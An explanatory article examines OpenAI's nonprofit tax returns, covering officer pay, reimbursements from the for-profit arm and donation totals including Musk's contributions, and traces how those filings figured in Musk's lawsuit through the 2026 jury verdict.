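The nonprofit's expense statement has a line for the pay of current directors, officers and key employees. The amount on that line should roughly match the column D total for the same people, though it can be higher because it may include benefits. The column D totals below are calculated from the individual entries.

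| Year | Column D total for directors, officers and key employees | Expense line |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,115,942 | $2,134,025 |
| 2017 | $1,374,006 | $1,415,556 |
| 2018 | $904,167 | $958,762 |
| 2019 | $260,418 | $269,515 |
| 2020 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2021 | $50,000 | $52,499 |
| 2022 | $50,000 | $58,226 |
| 2023 | $53,720 | $0 |
| 2024 | $12,933 | $12,933 |

Column D and the expense statement differ greatly only in 2023. Column D shows $50,000 for Clark and $3,720 for Shear, but the expense statement shows no officer pay, other salaries or payroll taxes. The column D amounts are probably not a mistake, because the nonprofit reported two employees that year, which fits Clark and Shear.

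Reimbursement is the most likely explanation. In the 2023 return, OpenAI wrote that a related organisation had "paid or reimbursed" Shear's compensation, and it used similar words for the other officers. Schedule R, which covers dealings with related organisations, lists $62,675 for sharing paid employees with OpenAI Global LLC, one of the for-profit companies, and $535,966 in reimbursements from that company to the nonprofit.

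The first amount is $8,955 more than the pay in column D. Payroll taxes could account for about $4,700 of the difference, based on the nonprofit's 2024 rate. That leaves about $4,200 unexplained, so the match is only approximate.

The way the same return reports rent supports this explanation. The nonprofit leased property or other assets to OpenAI Global for $2,426,005 but reported no rental income or occupancy costs. It seems to have subtracted the company's payments from its own costs instead of recording them as income. If it did the same with pay, full reimbursement would bring the reported expense to zero.

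Staff wages in earlier years show a similar pattern. In 2020 the nonprofit paid its five highest compensated employees $790,603, but its expense line for all other salaries was only $363,861. In 2019 that line was -$1,264,221, although that year's top five had received $891,907. Since wages can't be negative, the nonprofit must have entered credits larger than the year's wage bill. These may have been reimbursements from the new partnership, but the returns do not confirm this.

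For 2024, OpenAI dropped the word "reimbursed" from its explanation, and the two figures for officer pay match again. If the 2023 reimbursement covered Clark's and Shear's pay in full, the for-profit arm funded all the compensation in the 2023 table, including the $53,720 listed as coming from the nonprofit.

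## How reporters and litigants used the filings to trace early roles and funding

Until the for-profit arm began covering expenses in 2019, the nonprofit relied almost entirely on donations. Its returns list the total donated each year but not the donors' names. The yearly figures below come from ProPublica, and the running total is calculated from them.

| Year | Contributions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
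| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,784,637 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47,013,192 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96,930,989 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130,510,989 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133,172,450 |

After that the gifts almost stopped. The returns for 2021 to 2024 add about $5.0 million, nearly all of it in 2023.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. The gifts it reported up to 2020 come to about 13% of that. OpenAI does not seem to have treated the rest as money it was owed. It used accrual accounting in its 2016 return but reported no pledges receivable at the end of the year. Under accrual accounting, a charity normally records an unconditional pledge when the donor makes it.

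OpenAI has since said that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote in an email that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing $1 billion. The nonprofit ended up raising an amount much closer to the planned $100 million.

### The 2016 gifts

Several schedules in the 2016 return narrow down where that year's money came from. The details are in Siviq's data.

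Schedule L shows that Altman lent the nonprofit $3,750,000 for "Operations", under a written agreement that the board approved. Schedule M, which covers non-cash gifts, lists only one, of $3,784,637, valued at "Loan Balance". The gift is larger than the loan by $34,637, which is also the nonprofit's entire interest expense for the year. The nonprofit no longer owed the loan by the end of December, since its only liabilities were $92,657 in unpaid bills and accrued expenses.

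These documented entries suggest that Altman forgave the loan and its interest, and that OpenAI recorded this as a gift. He could in theory have transferred the debt to someone else who then cancelled it, but the return contains no sign of that.

Without this gift, exactly $10,000,000 of the year's contributions remains. Schedule A, on which a charity shows that it has broad public support, offers a clue about the source of that money. Any one private donor's gifts count only up to 2% of total support, or $275,694 for 2016, while gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full. OpenAI excluded $3,508,943 as over the limit, which is exactly the loan gift minus $275,694, so it excluded none of the $10 million.

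If OpenAI filled in the schedule correctly, no individual or private foundation gave it the $10 million directly. The money came either through one or more public charities or from at least 37 donors who each stayed under the limit. The second explanation is unlikely because the total is a round number.

Press reports have described a $10 million grant from the Musk Foundation, Musk's private charity, to a charity linked to Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman then ran. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, confirmed this route, finding that he had first given through YC.org. Her ruling, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes YC.org as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax exemption. It also puts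 Musk's regular gifts at $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, so $10 million would be two payments.

The claim that this $10 million was Musk's is still an inference. The Musk Foundation's Form 990-PF could confirm the grant, since private foundations must list their grants and recipients on that form. YC.org's Form 990 should list the onward payment to OpenAI. The amounts and years in the two filings would have to be consistent.

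According to the ruling, Musk also paid for OpenAI's office space from September 2016, but two quarterly payments would leave none of the $10 million for rent. The rent may have gone to the landlord without passing through the nonprofit's accounts, or an intermediary may have held it until 2017.

The related organisation that paid Clark in 2016 may well have been an affiliate of Y Combinator, given the link to YC.org, but this too is an inference.

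### How much Musk gave

On 15 March 2023 Musk tweeted that he had donated "~$100M" to OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. A week later he called it "the first $100 million". In May he told the television channel CNBC that the sum was "on the order of $50 million". The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, compared these statements with an investigation published the same month by the technology news site TechCrunch, which could trace only about $15 million to him.

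Public records were likely to understate Musk's donations because he switched from YC.org to donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity once the nonprofit had its own tax exemption. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go. The charity legally owns the money, so it makes the gift. Its tax return can show a grant to OpenAI but does not have to show whose account the money came from.

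Public returns show Musk's foundation giving money to a fund and the fund giving money to OpenAI, but not whether it was the same money. This probably explains much of the gap between TechCrunch's figure and the higher ones that came out in court.

The figure given for Musk's donations also changed during the litigation. After he first sued in early 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) put his donations at over $44 million when reporting an early ruling. By January 2026, the judge had listed a figure of approximately $38 million among the undisputed facts.

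The returns best fit the lowest of these figures. If other donors gave more than $90 million of the $133.2 million that OpenAI reported up to 2020, Musk gave less than $43.2 million. A figure above $44 million is possible only if OpenAI was also counting later gifts, such as the $5.0 million it received in 2023. It is unclear why the figure fell by about $6 million. Musk also gave OpenAI four Tesla cars, which went to employees as bonuses, but they were worth far too little to explain the difference.

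The $38 million includes $12.7 million for office space. That leaves about $25.3 million, or roughly five quarterly payments. If two arrived in 2016, the other three would fall in 2017, the year he stopped making them.

Musk was the nonprofit's main early donor, but his share of contributions fell after 2017. The judge found that he gave just under $10 million after leaving the board in February 2018, all of it for office space, so about $28 million came before then. That is about 60% of the contributions reported for 2016 and 2017, or 54% if none of the rent money went through the nonprofit's accounts. From 2018 to 2020, he gave at most about 12% of the $86.2 million contributed. The nonprofit's best year for gifts came after he had stopped his quarterly payments.

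At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed Musk on whether he had backed out of his financial commitment. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) described Musk as visibly irritated. Musk agreed he had talked of committing up to $1 billion, and said he gave less because he lost faith in the organisation. When he argued that his reputation had value too, the judge told him to answer the question, and he said, "In monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." The exchange comes from techyes.pages.dev's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a repost of coverage by The Verge.

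### What OpenAI used the returns to argue

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI broke the trust's terms by effectively becoming a closed-source business run for profit. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject his main claims without a trial and relied on the returns in two places in its motion.

OpenAI (2025) cited its tax filings as the source for the total of $133.2 million it received between 2016 and 2020. The amounts on the five returns add up to the same figure.

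The other use of the filings concerned the central issue in the case, whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. OpenAI argued that a gift creates a trust only if the donor gives it for a specific purpose, not for the charity's general purposes. Its returns and audited accounts had reported no gifts with donor restrictions. It also cited the IRS instructions for Form 990, under which a restriction must be narrower than the purposes in the charity's founding documents. OpenAI added that Musk had access to the filings and had never objected.

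The 2016 return partly supports OpenAI on both points. It lists all $2,569,398 of the nonprofit's year-end net assets as unrestricted, but that covers only what remained after the nonprofit had spent $11.2 million. OpenAI also reported on the return that it had given a copy to every board member before filing. Musk was on the board until February 2018, after the filing deadline, so he should have received one. He left before the 2017 return was due, and after that he had only the public's access to the filings unless OpenAI sent them to him.

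I think a bigger weakness is that OpenAI filled in the returns itself.

 They are evidence of how it classified the gifts, and much weaker evidence of what Musk and his co-founders had agreed.

The judge refused OpenAI's request in January 2026. Musk had testified that he attached two conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would stay a nonprofit, and she found a genuine dispute about whether he had set those conditions. She also held that a gift can create a trust even if its purpose overlaps with the charity's mission, as when someone gives money to a research hospital for medical research. This weakens the argument based on the tax returns. A condition that only repeats the charity's founding purposes would not count as a restriction under the IRS definition, so Musk's alleged conditions could have existed without appearing on a Form 990.

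OpenAI also argued that Musk had made no cash donations to it, because YC.org and the donor-advised funds legally owned the money when they passed it on. That argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier public statement about how much it had raised "from Elon". The judge held that Musk did not lose his right to sue by using intermediaries, since they had carried out gifts he recommended. She relied on exhibits about his gifts and on testimony from Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money.

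### Facts that rested on other evidence

The only tax document the ruling mentions is the nonprofit's application for tax exemption, which it dates to 2016. It does not name Form 990. Microsoft, which Musk had also sued, pointed out that the application disclosed no agreement between Musk and OpenAI. The judge replied that this contradicted Musk's account but did not cancel out his other evidence about what Microsoft knew.

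The returns don't give Musk's early title of co-chair, and both OpenAI's motion and the ruling cite the same exhibit for it, the 2015 launch announcement. The motion, relying partly on Musk's own sworn answer, gives the same resignation date as the 2018 return, 21 February 2018, while the ruling gives 20 February.

In that answer, Musk also agreed that he had been a "member" of the nonprofit until he resigned. OpenAI used this to argue that a California law on charitable fundraising did not protect him, because it excludes appeals made to a charity's members. But OpenAI had told the IRS in its 2016 return that it had no members. The law and the tax form may define the word differently, but the return would have been an obvious document for Musk's lawyers to cite in reply.

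Both sides took the nonprofit's purpose from its certificate of incorporation. The original December 2015 version said the nonprofit would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute" in April 2020. The mission statement in the 2016 return describes OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and expresses a wish to share its plans and capabilities openly. The ruling quotes the first phrase, but its source is an August 2016 Microsoft presentation, not the return.

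The question that decided the case was when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. For his fraud claim the limit was three years, so he could not have discovered the facts before August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept the benefit of his gifts, it was two years. The ruling sets out this evidence:

- Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled".
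- Altman emailed him a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019.
- Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment in July 2019.

Musk answered that the change had been gradual and that he learned its true extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. He argued that OpenAI's public statements had hidden how much of its staff and intellectual property had left the nonprofit.

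The returns are relevant to that last argument, although the court did not discuss them on that point in its ruling. The 2019 return, due by November 2020 at the latest, showed that related organisations provided most of the listed people's pay. A reader could have seen from it, well before August 2021, that staff were moving, but the pay table had no information about the intellectual property.

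### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors found on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk, says his lawsuit was not filed on time* (2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

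The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). They made no finding on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, so the jury did not rule on the argument OpenAI based on its tax returns.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). The status of the appeal in late 2026 is unconfirmed.
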